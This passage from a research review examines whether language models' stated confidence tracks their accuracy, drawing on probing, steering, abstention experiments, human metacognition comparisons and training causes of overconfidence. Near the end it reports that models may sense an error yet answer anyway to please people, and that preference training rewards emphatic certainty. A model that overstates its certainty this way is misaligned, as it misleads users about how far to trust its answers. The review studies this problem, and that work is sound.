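That name goes beyond what the experiment tested. The combined prompt asked for the rating first and the solution afterwards, and the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could contaminate them. At most, the effect came from the instruction to solve the problem. It might also have come from the prompts' different endings, since one ends by asking for a confidence score and the other with directions on how to set out the answer. The change of sign is a large effect and deserves an explanation, but the experiment shows only that the two prompts gave different results.

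Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reasoning more directly in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They used the 32-billion-parameter Eternis-Forecaster, a version of Qwen3 trained to forecast world events. In some runs they let the model reason as usual, and in others they inserted an empty reasoning section so that it had to answer immediately. Its average stated confidence on each question was almost the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main set of questions and of 0.78 and 0.87 on two others.

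### What a probe can find

Miao and Ungar conclude that models give poor confidence ratings because they fail to read out information they already have. They use this idea to correct the ratings, steering each one towards the accuracy that the first probe predicts. But their evidence that a model has the information is that a probe can find it, and a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

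Kumaran and colleagues found that their probes could also predict Gemma's ratings from the token after the line break, where steering and patching had no effect. That token contained the information, but the model did not use it there. As in studies of brain regions, researchers can only show that a model uses information by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. Miao and Ungar did this for the confidence direction but do not report doing it for the accuracy direction.

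A probe can also succeed by recognising the type of question. In early layers, the probes that Ghosh and colleagues trained on factual questions were often no better than a classifier that used only the question's words. But on school arithmetic problems, their probes beat that classifier in all four models with a valid comparison. For one model, the probe's AUROC was 0.71, while the classifier's was 0.50, no better than chance. So probes can pick up something the model has computed, but we need this kind of comparison to know when they have. Maths problems differ a lot in difficulty, so Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe could partly have been detecting surface features of hard problems.

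Probes also have an advantage over the model because researchers train them on the correct answers. On forecasting questions, Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with the confidence stated by the 8-billion-parameter Eternis-Forecaster. The two separated right forecasts from wrong ones almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated confidence. But the probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe was better calibrated because it had learned from thousands of examples how often forecasts of each kind come true.

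### Can both accounts be right?

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar describe it as largely detached from accuracy. Model size alone cannot explain the disagreement, because both teams studied versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

The timing of the request probably matters more. Gemma rated an answer it had already given, whereas Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances of solving a problem before attempting it. Miao and Ungar's models therefore had no assessment of an answer to store at a line break. Kumaran and colleagues found that activations just before Gemma began its answer were only weakly related to its later rating, and that changing those activations did not affect the rating. Multiple-choice questions may be different, because the possible answers are already in the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use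 Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report that activations just before the answer to such a question predict the confidence the model then states.

The two findings also concern different things, so both could hold in the same model. Kumaran and colleagues show that a rating reflects more than token probability, but this leaves open how accurate the rating is. Gemma's ratings, with an AUROC of 0.71, were related to accuracy, but not very closely. A model could store a real but imperfect assessment of each answer and also contain further information about the answer's accuracy that the rating doesn't reflect.

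Errors could also arise when a model converts its stored state into a number. Zhao and colleagues traced the inflated scores in their small models to a limited set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that act just before the model states its confidence. In cases where a model had been confidently wrong, cutting the connections between these components removed 74–79% of its preference for high scores over low ones. The components were largely the same across question sets, and most were not the ones that produced the answers. A model built like this could store a reasonable assessment of its answers and still say "95%" most of the time.

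Nobody has yet tested these findings together in one model, which would mean looking for Miao and Ungar's two directions at the line break after an answer. None of these researchers has examined the internal workings of the leading commercial models, which are far larger than the ones studied here. The largest model studied is GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI with about 106 billion parameters. Sarfati and colleagues found that its stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.78 for a probe of its activations, so this larger model's activations also held information about its accuracy that was missing from its stated confidence.

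## Does stated confidence report likely correctness or readiness to commit?

Stated confidence often separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, and a model's activations can contain information about accuracy that its ratings leave out. A rating of 90% may therefore reflect more than the estimated chance that an answer is right. Two studies from Google DeepMind suggest that ratings partly follow whether the model will commit to its answer or withhold it.

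### Do models act on their confidence?

A model could contain a confidence signal that has no effect on its behaviour. In a study of abstention published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether such a signal affects behaviour in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two large models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The experiment had four phases and used 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

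In phase 1, the model had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of its choice, adjusted by temperature scaling, then showed the model its answer and asked for a rating on the scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In phase 2, they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right, a small gain over the 64% it got right in phase 1, when it had to answer every question.

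The phase 1 signals predicted which questions a model would skip, even though the model had no way to abstain in phase 1. For GPT-4o, an increase of 0.1 in token probability lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Token probability was a much better predictor than the difficulty of the question, its wording, or how much relevant text a Wikipedia search found.

In Phase 3, the researchers steered only Gemma, using a direction they built from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. Steering did not make Gemma more knowledgeable. Of the questions it answered, it got 59% right when steered towards low confidence and 54% right when steered towards high confidence.

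This is good evidence that abstention depends on an internal state that researchers can adjust, but weaker evidence that the state is confidence. The researchers sorted the questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of the abstain option. The steering direction may therefore partly represent a leaning towards or away from that option, in which case we would expect adding it to change how often Gemma abstains.

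In phase 4, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions they skipped. They did not follow the thresholds exactly. When GPT-4o's token probability was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. For DeepSeek the figure was 76%, close to the 80% expected if it had followed the instruction exactly. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

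Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones in all four models (AUROCs of 0.53–0.60 versus 0.63–0.75). But adding it to token probability improved the prediction of abstention in every model in both phase 2 and phase 4, though only barely for DeepSeek in phase 4. Stated confidence therefore contains information about whether a model will abstain that token probability lacks, and this information seems to have little to do with whether the answer is right.

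### Rating first, deciding later

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this more directly. A model first answers a question. In a separate prompt, it sees the question and its answer and rates its confidence, without being told that a decision will follow. In a third prompt, it sees them again and decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain, in which case the user gets "I don't know". The experiments with monkeys and rats used opting out or giving up as the measure of confidence. Here the model also gives a rating, so Kumaran could check whether the rating was a better predictor of the model's decision or of its answer's correctness.

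He tested four models without written reasoning on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one factual and one in science and engineering. Abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83% across the eight combinations of model and question set. In every combination, the model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points.

Kumaran measured how well each confidence signal predicted the decision with a second AUROC, which compares the answers a model commits to with those it withholds. He then defined

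decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

On the factual questions, Gemma 4 31B's stated confidence predicted abstention (AUROC 0.796) better than correctness (0.533), a gap of 0.263. Token probability scored 0.635 for abstention and 0.663 for correctness, a gap of −0.028. Over all 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, including those with reasoning models, the average gap was +0.16 for stated confidence and not distinguishable from zero for token probability. On the factual questions, however, the gap for token probability reached +0.14 for Gemma 3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

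### Why a gap proves little on its own

Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it reflected only a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness. Suppose a model gives ten answers 90% confidence and gets nine right, then gives another ten 60% confidence and gets six right. If it commits to every answer at 90% and withholds every answer at 60%, its stated confidence predicts these decisions without error, so the AUROC for abstention is 1.0. Because one answer at 90% is wrong and six at 60% are right, the AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, which leaves a gap of 0.30.

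The gap arises because the decision follows directly from the rating, while the truth of an answer also depends on things the model does not know. Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to solve it by removing from stated confidence whatever it shares with the evidence for the answer. He uses token probability to represent that evidence, since it was the best guide to correctness in these models. For each combination, he fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability, and keeps what the line fails to predict:

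leftover = stated confidence − (a + b × token probability).

If a is 52% and b is 0.4, an answer with a token probability of 70% should get a rating of 80%. The leftover is +10 points if the model rates the answer 90%, and −15 if it rates it 65%. Kumaran then asks whether answers with a higher leftover are more likely to be right, and whether the model is more likely to commit to them. He argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy reading of the evidence, the leftover would be noise and would predict neither.

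The part of stated confidence not shared with token probability predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from token probability whatever it shared with stated confidence. The table gives the medians over the eight combinations, with stated confidence measured on the ten-label scale.

| Signal | AUROC for abstention | AUROC for correctness |
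|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Token probability | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Leftover of stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Leftover of token probability | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Stated confidence was barely better than token probability at predicting abstention, but much worse at predicting correctness. The second difference is the main reason stated confidence has a larger gap between how well it predicts abstention and how well it predicts correctness.

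In four of the eight combinations, the leftover's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so answers with a higher leftover were less likely to be right. Kumaran takes this reversal as strong evidence that the leftover is not further information about whether an answer is correct. However, the reversal may be a side effect of models using so few different ratings. For example, if two answers both get a rating of 95% but have token probabilities of 90% and 60%, the line above predicts ratings of 88% and 76%, so the leftovers are +7 and +19. The answer with the weaker evidence has the higher leftover, although the model rated both the same.

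When ratings barely vary, the leftover mostly reverses the order of the token probabilities. For example, when Gemma 4 was asked for a number from 0 to 100 on the science and engineering questions, it gave 100 almost every time. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.79 for correctness, so an exact reversal would have had 0.21, and the leftover had 0.22. Kumaran treats that case as unusable, but a milder form of the same effect could have lowered the other scores.

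Another of his analyses does not have this problem. He used token probability and both kinds of stated confidence (labels and numbers) together to predict each outcome, then calculated for each signal the share of the explained variation that only that signal could account for. For correctness, token probability contributed 42–87%, while the stated ratings typically contributed about 2%. For abstention, the more useful of the two ratings contributed a median of 34%, and token probability 11%. So the main finding still holds. In these models, stated confidence adds little to token probability when predicting whether an answer is right, but considerably more when predicting whether the model will commit to it.

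### What Gemma's activations predict

Kumaran calls the internal state behind this pattern commit-readiness, because it predicts whether a model will stand by its answer or withhold it. Before Gemma 4 had seen the prompt about abstaining, he recorded its activations at the token just after its answer, where earlier work on Gemma 3 had found a stored assessment. A probe trained to predict the model's later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one trained to predict whether the answer was correct reached only about 0.66. In Gemma 3 the figures were 0.95 and 0.64. The two probes' directions were almost exactly orthogonal in both models.

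Gemma 4's answers fell into two fairly distinct clusters along the decision direction. The smaller cluster contained about 15.7% of the answers, and the model later withheld 15.3%. Most answers seemed to be already sorted into those to give and those to withhold before withholding came up.

The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising than it looks. The decision comes from the same model reading the same question and answer, with no randomness in how it picks its reply, so the wording of the prompt is the only other thing that affects the decision. Whether the answer is correct, however, depends on the world. Even if a model decided solely on its best judgment of correctness, its activations would predict its decisions better than they predicted whether the answers were correct.

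It is also unclear when this state arises. At the end of the question, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68, and Kumaran concludes that the signal appears largely after the model has answered. But the model had not yet read the answer options when the question ended, so reading them might account for some of the later increase in AUROC. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3's activations just before it answered, when it had read the options, already predicted abstention. The activations predicted it even when the researchers controlled for both token probability and stated confidence (AUROC 0.77).

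Kumaran also used steering to test whether the state affects the decision to answer or abstain. He computed one direction from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low token probability, then removed the part each shared with the other. Steering Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence made it abstain more often. Steering the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. The direction specific to token probability also changed how often it abstained, so the decision seems to depend on both. He did not try this in Gemma 3, where the two original directions were too similar to separate usefully (cosine about 0.80). The two kinds of confidence may be much more distinct in some models than in others.

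### Reasoning models

The gap also appeared in four reasoning models: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K2, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3 235B with its reasoning switched on. Kumaran gave them four sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts. Stated confidence predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median gap of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly all its confidence ratings were about the same.

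Stated confidence can track abstention much more closely than correctness and still be informative about correctness. On the science and engineering questions, gpt-oss-120b's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for abstention and 0.77 for correctness, and the correctness figure was higher than for any of the models without reasoning.

Token probability did much worse here than before. Kumaran could measure it in seven of the combinations, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of them. For Qwen3 on the science and engineering questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for token probability.

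The likely reason is that a reasoning model has usually reached a conclusion before it writes its answer. Suppose it alternates between options B and D for several paragraphs and then writes "so it must be D". It will then almost certainly answer D, even if its argument for D was weak. The probability of the answer token therefore reflects the conclusion already written and provides little information about how uncertain the reasoning was.

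Kumaran tried to get around this by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and having the model answer at once. This was often too late for the easier questions, because the models had already settled on an answer. On a harder set it was too early, and Gemini's token probability had an AUROC for correctness of about 0.52 at the cut-off, compared with 0.58 once the reasoning was complete.

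This also weakens the leftover test for reasoning models. After Kumaran controlled for token probability and whether the answer was right, stated confidence typically kept 87% of its power to predict abstention. But if token probability contains little of the evidence, controlling for it leaves most of the evidence in stated confidence, and what remains may still be largely an estimate of correctness.

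### Readiness to commit, or a mistaken estimate?

Even in the models without reasoning, token probability is an imperfect stand-in for the evidence, since its AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. How much it explains also depends on the model. On the factual questions, controlling for token probability and actual correctness reduced the power of labelled ratings to predict abstention by 83% for GPT-4o but only 8% for Gemma 4.

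The leftover test has a deeper problem. Kumaran's argument that noise would predict neither outcome holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. A model's estimate of its own accuracy can be wrong, and the same error can then affect both. Suppose a model overestimates its accuracy on questions about the Olympics. It will rate those answers too highly and commit to too many of them, though they are no more accurate than its other answers. The leftover will then predict commitment but not correctness, as Kumaran found, even though the model's ratings express its estimate of correctness.

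Kumaran partly accepts this. He notes that an inaccurate estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, and he does not claim that stated confidence is uninformative about the truth. "Commit-readiness" is therefore safest as a name for what the ratings predict. These experiments do not show whether a rating is a poor estimate of correctness or a good report of readiness.

Changing the stakes before asking for the rating could show whether it reports likely correctness or readiness to commit. Making the penalty for a wrong answer ten times larger doesn't change the chance that the answer is right, but it should make a sensible model less ready to commit. The rating should therefore fall only if it reports readiness. Neither study did this, since both collected the ratings before abstention came up.

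The test would only work on a model whose decisions respond to the stakes, and many seem not to. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told the penalty for a wrong answer and could abstain. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. Yet raising the penalty had almost no effect on how often the models abstained. Their stated confidence was often informative, so when penalties were high, the models lost many points they could have kept by acting on it.

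This does not contradict Kumaran's results, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the answers. A model can withhold the answers it rates lowest and still withhold far too few. Qwen3 got 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam right and withheld 25% of its answers. The models in phase 4 abstained more when the threshold rose, but there the researchers stated the required confidence. Models may fail to work it out from a penalty.

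The task is also artificial in that no real user was waiting for an answer, and the standard prompt falsely warned that some questions had no correct option. A model might have abstained because it believed the warning. When Kumaran repeated the experiment without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions fell from 72% to 35%, but stated confidence still had a positive gap in nearly every combination.

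Another possible cause is that the prompts for the rating and the decision are very similar. In both, the model sees its previous answer and assesses it, whereas the token probability is measured as the model answers. Similar prompts might produce similar responses whatever the model's internal state. This cannot be the whole explanation, because stated confidence also helped predict abstention in the earlier study, where the model could abstain while answering.

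Kumaran led both studies and the work on the stored assessment, and all three rely heavily on the same kind of factual questions. The closest evidence from other researchers suggests a looser connection between stated confidence and readiness to commit. The models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often declined bets on questions where they had stated very high confidence, which should have been rare if stated confidence simply reported readiness to commit.

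## Is a model's stated confidence like a human feeling of certainty?

A feeling of certainty is different from a report of it. In a study by Bang and colleagues, participants gave bold and timid partners different confidence ratings even when the dots they were judging were equally clear. The simplest version of the analogy misses this difference because it treats a model's stated confidence as its feeling and token probability as its evidence. A fairer version also includes whatever happens in the model between the evidence and the report.

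| | In a person | Proposed counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What the person perceives and remembers | Token probabilities |
| Internal evaluation | Felt confidence | A state in the activations that affects the rating, such as the one Gemma stores after an answer |
| Report | "I'm 90% sure" | Stated confidence |

### The case for the analogy

The best argument for the analogy is that Gemma's internal states function in some of the same ways as felt confidence. One of these states forms before anyone asks Gemma to rate its confidence, much as people feel that they know a name without deciding to assess their memory. Researchers can change this state while keeping the question and answer the same, as they can change people's confidence with a weak electric current. Steering also changed how often Gemma abstained.

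However, a car's fuel gauge has similar properties, and nobody concludes that it feels anything. Its reading changes unprompted, can be wrong if the float sticks, and leads drivers to stop for petrol.

Steyvers and Peters point out other similarities. Koriat has proposed that people feel surer when the answers that come to mind agree, and researchers estimate a model's confidence by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. But the researchers do the sampling and counting, so this does not show that the model compares possible answers itself. People and models also tend to be overconfident, but this is weak evidence that their confidence arises in the same way. A person or model that always reports 75% confidence will be overconfident on a test where it gets half the answers right, and underconfident on one where it gets 90% right.

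### Is token probability the model's evidence?

A model's evidence is the text in its prompt and whatever training has put into its parameters. The model computes token probability from that evidence, so token probability is closer to the running total that Kiani and Shadlen proposed for their monkeys. It also depends on how the model is likely to phrase its reply. If a model states 95% confidence in an answer with a token probability of 60%, the two figures differ, but either or both could be too high or too low for the evidence.

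Token probabilities differ from a person's evidence, which the person can use to reach a judgment. Ackerman (2025) explains in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that a model computes these probabilities from the output of its last layer, so it cannot use them directly while choosing the token, although earlier layers may contain a related signal. An outside observer can read the probabilities exactly if the developer allows it.

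Nobody can read a person's felt confidence in this way. Researchers can also ask a language model the same question repeatedly in fresh conversations, whereas a person may remember their earlier answer. These differences make models easier to study, but researchers still have to interpret the numbers they get.

### Before and after a task

People can use how hard an answer was to find as a clue to whether it is right. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, argue that chatbots almost certainly lack such clues because they lack the experiences that produce them. If so, doing a task should help people judge their performance more than it helps chatbots judge theirs.

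The researchers tested this in three experiments. Participants estimated their score after a few practice questions, did the task without learning their results, and then estimated their score again. The tasks were to identify 20 quick sketches, answer 22 trivia questions, and answer 30 questions about an unnamed university using data that was not available online. Between 110 and 164 people did each task, and the researchers ran each chatbot 30 times on the sketches and 100 times on the other tasks. The table shows the average error of the estimates, in questions, before and after the task.

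| | Sketches | Trivia | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash describes people who expect 18 right answers, get 15, and afterwards estimate about 16. But people's estimates clearly improved only on the sketches. Their improvement on the university questions could have been chance, and after the trivia they became so underconfident that their average estimate was below the score that guessing would produce. ChatGPT and Gemini never improved, but Haiku did both times and Sonnet did once.

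Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of the 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right. Its later estimate evidently did not reflect how badly it had done, but this does not show that models lack any internal sign of difficulty. ChatGPT's estimates of its total also got worse on the sketches, yet its ratings of individual guesses separated right from wrong almost as well as people's did (an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.79 for people). A model might have a useful signal for each answer and still misjudge its total, for example by adding up inflated ratings. Rating 20 guesses at 80% each would give an estimated total of 16.

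Similar scores can also come from different ways of judging. People and ChatGPT were confident about the same sketches, with a correlation of 0.88, but on the trivia questions the correlation was 0.17 and could have been chance. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview, Oppenheimer says he is not sure the research team entirely agrees on whether people and models use the same processes.

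### Tests without self-report

A model can learn from human writing how people describe their certainty, so a convincing description is weak evidence of an internal state. Ackerman therefore designed two games, inspired by research on animals, in which a model has to use its confidence rather than describe it.

In the Delegate Game, the model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and its goal is to get the highest team score. The prompt shows how well the teammate did on similar questions. Ackerman had already given the model the same questions without a teammate, so he could check whether it now passed the teammate the ones it had got wrong. He controlled for signs of difficulty that anyone could see, such as a question's length and topic.

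Many models tended to skip questions they had earlier got wrong, but the effect was small. Across four sets of questions, the correlation between getting a question right earlier and choosing to answer it was never above 0.3. When Ackerman used the spread of the model's earlier token probabilities instead of whether it had been right, the correlation reached almost 0.5. This suggests that some models act on an internal signal related to those probabilities. Newer models generally did better, and the newest in the study dates from August 2025, so current models may well do better.

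Models also relied on misleading clues. Several passed on more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team ever scored higher than its better member would have alone, and it did so on just two of the four sets.

In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said. Because models change some answers anyway, he compared this with a version in which he told the model that its earlier answer was lost in transmission. Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but the increase was at most about half what it should have been. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini succeeded on both multiple-choice sets in a way he could not explain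 by a simpler strategy.

Ackerman suggests that these abilities are different in kind from people's, partly because the models were no better at judging their factual knowledge than their reasoning. But he didn't test any human participants, and he bases his view that people are better at judging their factual knowledge on introspection.

### Meta-d′

Cash and colleagues' AUROCs suggest that models' confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's do, or slightly better. However, Steyvers and Peters point out that AUROC also depends on how good the person or model is at the task. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) recommends correcting for this with meta-d′, a measure from psychology.

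In Fleming and Daw's simplest model, the signal averages +1 when dots move right and −1 when they move left. The distance between these averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is called d′ and shows how well a person can tell the directions apart. Here d′ is 2, so the person is right about 84% of the time, and if their confidence uses all the information in the signal, its AUROC is about 0.80. A second person, whose signal averages only +0.5 or −0.5, has a d′ of 1 and is right about 69% of the time. Even if they use their signal equally well, their confidence has an AUROC of only about 0.66. The difference in AUROC comes from how well each person sees the dots, not from how well they judge their own answers.

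Meta-d′ is the d′ that someone who used all their information would need in order to give ratings as informative as the ones observed. Suppose the first person's ratings are only as informative as the ideal ratings of someone with a d′ of 1.5. Then

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′ = 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

An M-ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information behind the choice. It can exceed 1 if more information arrives between the choice and the rating.

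Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5 and two models from DeepSeek and Mistral AI on three tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings reflected much of the available information but not all of it. GPT-5's d′ for spotting a missing "the" was more than twice that of the other models, but its M-ratio was not clearly higher. A model's M-ratio also varied between tasks, so one task cannot establish how good its metacognition is in general.

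These numbers don't show that models beat people, because Irak and colleagues measured people's metacognitive efficiency on very different tasks. Cash and colleagues' trivia questions had only two options each, so they would allow a fairer comparison.

Meta-d′ does not suit open questions, such as asking for someone's birthday. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) withdrew his earlier M-ratios for this reason. His questions offered no choice between two alternatives, so he had treated "right" and "wrong" as the alternatives. Both d′ and meta-d′ therefore came from the same comparison of confidence with correctness, and their ratio stayed close to 1 however good the model's metacognition was.

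Cacioli now measures how much a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. If its confidence sorts them into two equal groups, one 90% right and the other 10% right, it removes about 53% of the uncertainty. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, token probability removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty on TriviaQA. He did not test stated confidence.

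### Learned words and experience

A person's felt confidence is an experience, and none of these experiments shows that a model has one. A model could store an assessment of its answer, act on it and report it without feeling anything. Nobody can observe a monkey's experience directly either, but monkeys have brains much like ours, and this similarity, which language models lack, is a reason to think monkeys feel something.

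A model's stated confidence may also have little to do with its accuracy. It could learn from human writing that people sound sure about capital cities and unsure about obscure dates, and imitate them without assessing its own answers. Something like this may have happened in the Delegate Game. Ackerman had some models estimate how many college-educated people would know each answer. These estimates, together with other visible signs of difficulty, often predicted the models' choices at least as well as the models' earlier performance did.

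One reply is that people also learn phrases like "90% sure" from others and adjust what they say to their audience. Learned words can still describe something real, so the fact that a model learned its words from text does not show that they describe nothing.

Children presumably have some state of confidence before they learn what to call it, since monkeys and rats act on their confidence without any language. A language model instead starts with text about people's certainty, and pretraining rewards it for predicting that text, whether or not the text fits the model's own accuracy. Any connection between the words and the model's accuracy has to develop during training. Kumaran and colleagues found an imperfect connection in Gemma, and it may be stronger or weaker in other models.

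### Using the analogy

The analogy is useful for designing experiments, because methods for studying animals that cannot describe their confidence also work on models whose descriptions we have reason to doubt. It also helps to separate two explanations for a confident mistake. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* discusses both: the model may not detect its error, or it may contain signs of the error but give the answer anyway because training has taught it to please people.

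The analogy is misleading when it leads people to interpret "I'm certain" from a model as they would from a friend. A friend who says this usually feels certain, and that feeling is usually somewhat connected to what the friend knows. A model's use of the same words may reflect an assessment of the answer, the way people usually talk about the topic, or a general tendency to express high confidence.

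## Does training on human text and human ratings make models sound too certain?

A general tendency to express high confidence presumably comes from training, and there are three likely causes, which could all affect the same model. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text in which people may sound surer than they should. In preference training, it learns to produce answers that people rate highly, and people may rate confident answers too highly. Developers also often compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better if it guesses.

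### Imitating text

After answering a trivia question, a model might write that its answer has a 90% chance of being right. It could have learned to write "90%" mainly from texts about the question's subject, or mainly from texts in which people give percentages on any subject. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to find out which, using a method they call TracVC. TracVC requires access to a model's training data, so they mostly studied the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes that data.

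For each question, TracVC searches the training data for the ten texts whose words best match the question and the model's answer, and the ten that best match the request for a probability and the model's reply. It then calculates how training would adjust the model's parameters to make each text more probable, and how it would adjust them to make the whole exchange about the question more probable, including the stated confidence. TracVC uses the cosine between the two adjustments to estimate how much the text influenced the model. A high cosine suggests that training on the text also made the exchange more probable.

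For each question, the researchers paired each of ten texts about the subject with each of ten texts about confidence, making 100 pairs. Across five sets of questions, the text about the subject had more influence in about 59% of pairs for OLMo2-7B (a ratio of 1.42 to 1), but in only 44% for OLMo2-13B (0.78 to 1). Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may imitate the language of certainty instead of basing its confidence on relevant content.

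This is weak evidence of imitation. A search for matching words misses texts that discuss the same subject in different words, and can pick out irrelevant texts that share a few. The influence scores are also noisy, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, and they conflict for the 13B model. Its ratio favours texts about confidence, but its average scores were higher for texts about the subject.

Another result suggests that the ratio may mostly reflect the rest of the exchange rather than the stated confidence. When the researchers left the stated confidence out of the calculation, the ratios barely changed, at 1.41 and 0.75. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but a measure of why a model wrote "90%" ought to depend on whether the "90%" is there. A high ratio also wouldn't show that a model's confidence is justified, because a text about the right subject can contain a mistake.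 The researchers did not run the direct test of removing the influential texts and training a model again.

In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) looked for imitation by counting words such as "probably" and "certainly" in several collections of text and in the answers of six commercial models. Words that were more common in the texts were usually more common in the answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. The correlations for percentages were weaker, between 0.06 and 0.47. The researchers could not check whether the models had trained on these texts.

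Some percentages are also more common in some collections than in others. News articles often contain "100%" because they quote people who say they are completely sure. "50%" is more common in books and on Reddit than in scientific papers. People also like round numbers, which may be why models often state their confidence in multiples of 5.

A model can copy how people express confidence without having the same reasons. Ulmer and colleagues review research showing that people hedge to be polite, especially to a boss or a teacher, and hedge when a mistake would have serious consequences. Speakers who sound certain and turn out to be wrong also lose credibility. Different people use "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, but each person tends to use such words fairly consistently.

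Models seem to lack this consistency. The researchers gave the six models 250 trivia questions and had them play roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. Without a role, most models either didn't say how certain they were or said it only in words or only in numbers. When they played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always said how certain they were, often in both words and numbers. The calibration of their percentages varied widely between roles, even though the questions were the same, with an expected calibration error (ECE) as high as 0.44. Some of these differences may come from following instructions rather than imitating people, because the researchers told the model, for example, that the employee wanted to impress the boss.

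Human text cannot be the whole explanation for overconfidence, because some models that have learned only from text hedge a great deal.

### Training on people's preferences

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models: a base model, one also trained on example responses, and one trained with RLHF as well. The first two used hedges, such as "I'm not sure", more often than emphatic phrases, such as "I'm 100% certain", while the RLHF model used emphatic phrases more often. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between the base and chat versions.

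To find out why, the researchers tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's", so the scores could not depend on whether the answer was right. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Developers usually fit a reward model so that the difference d between two scores gives the probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring response:

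P(rater prefers it) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

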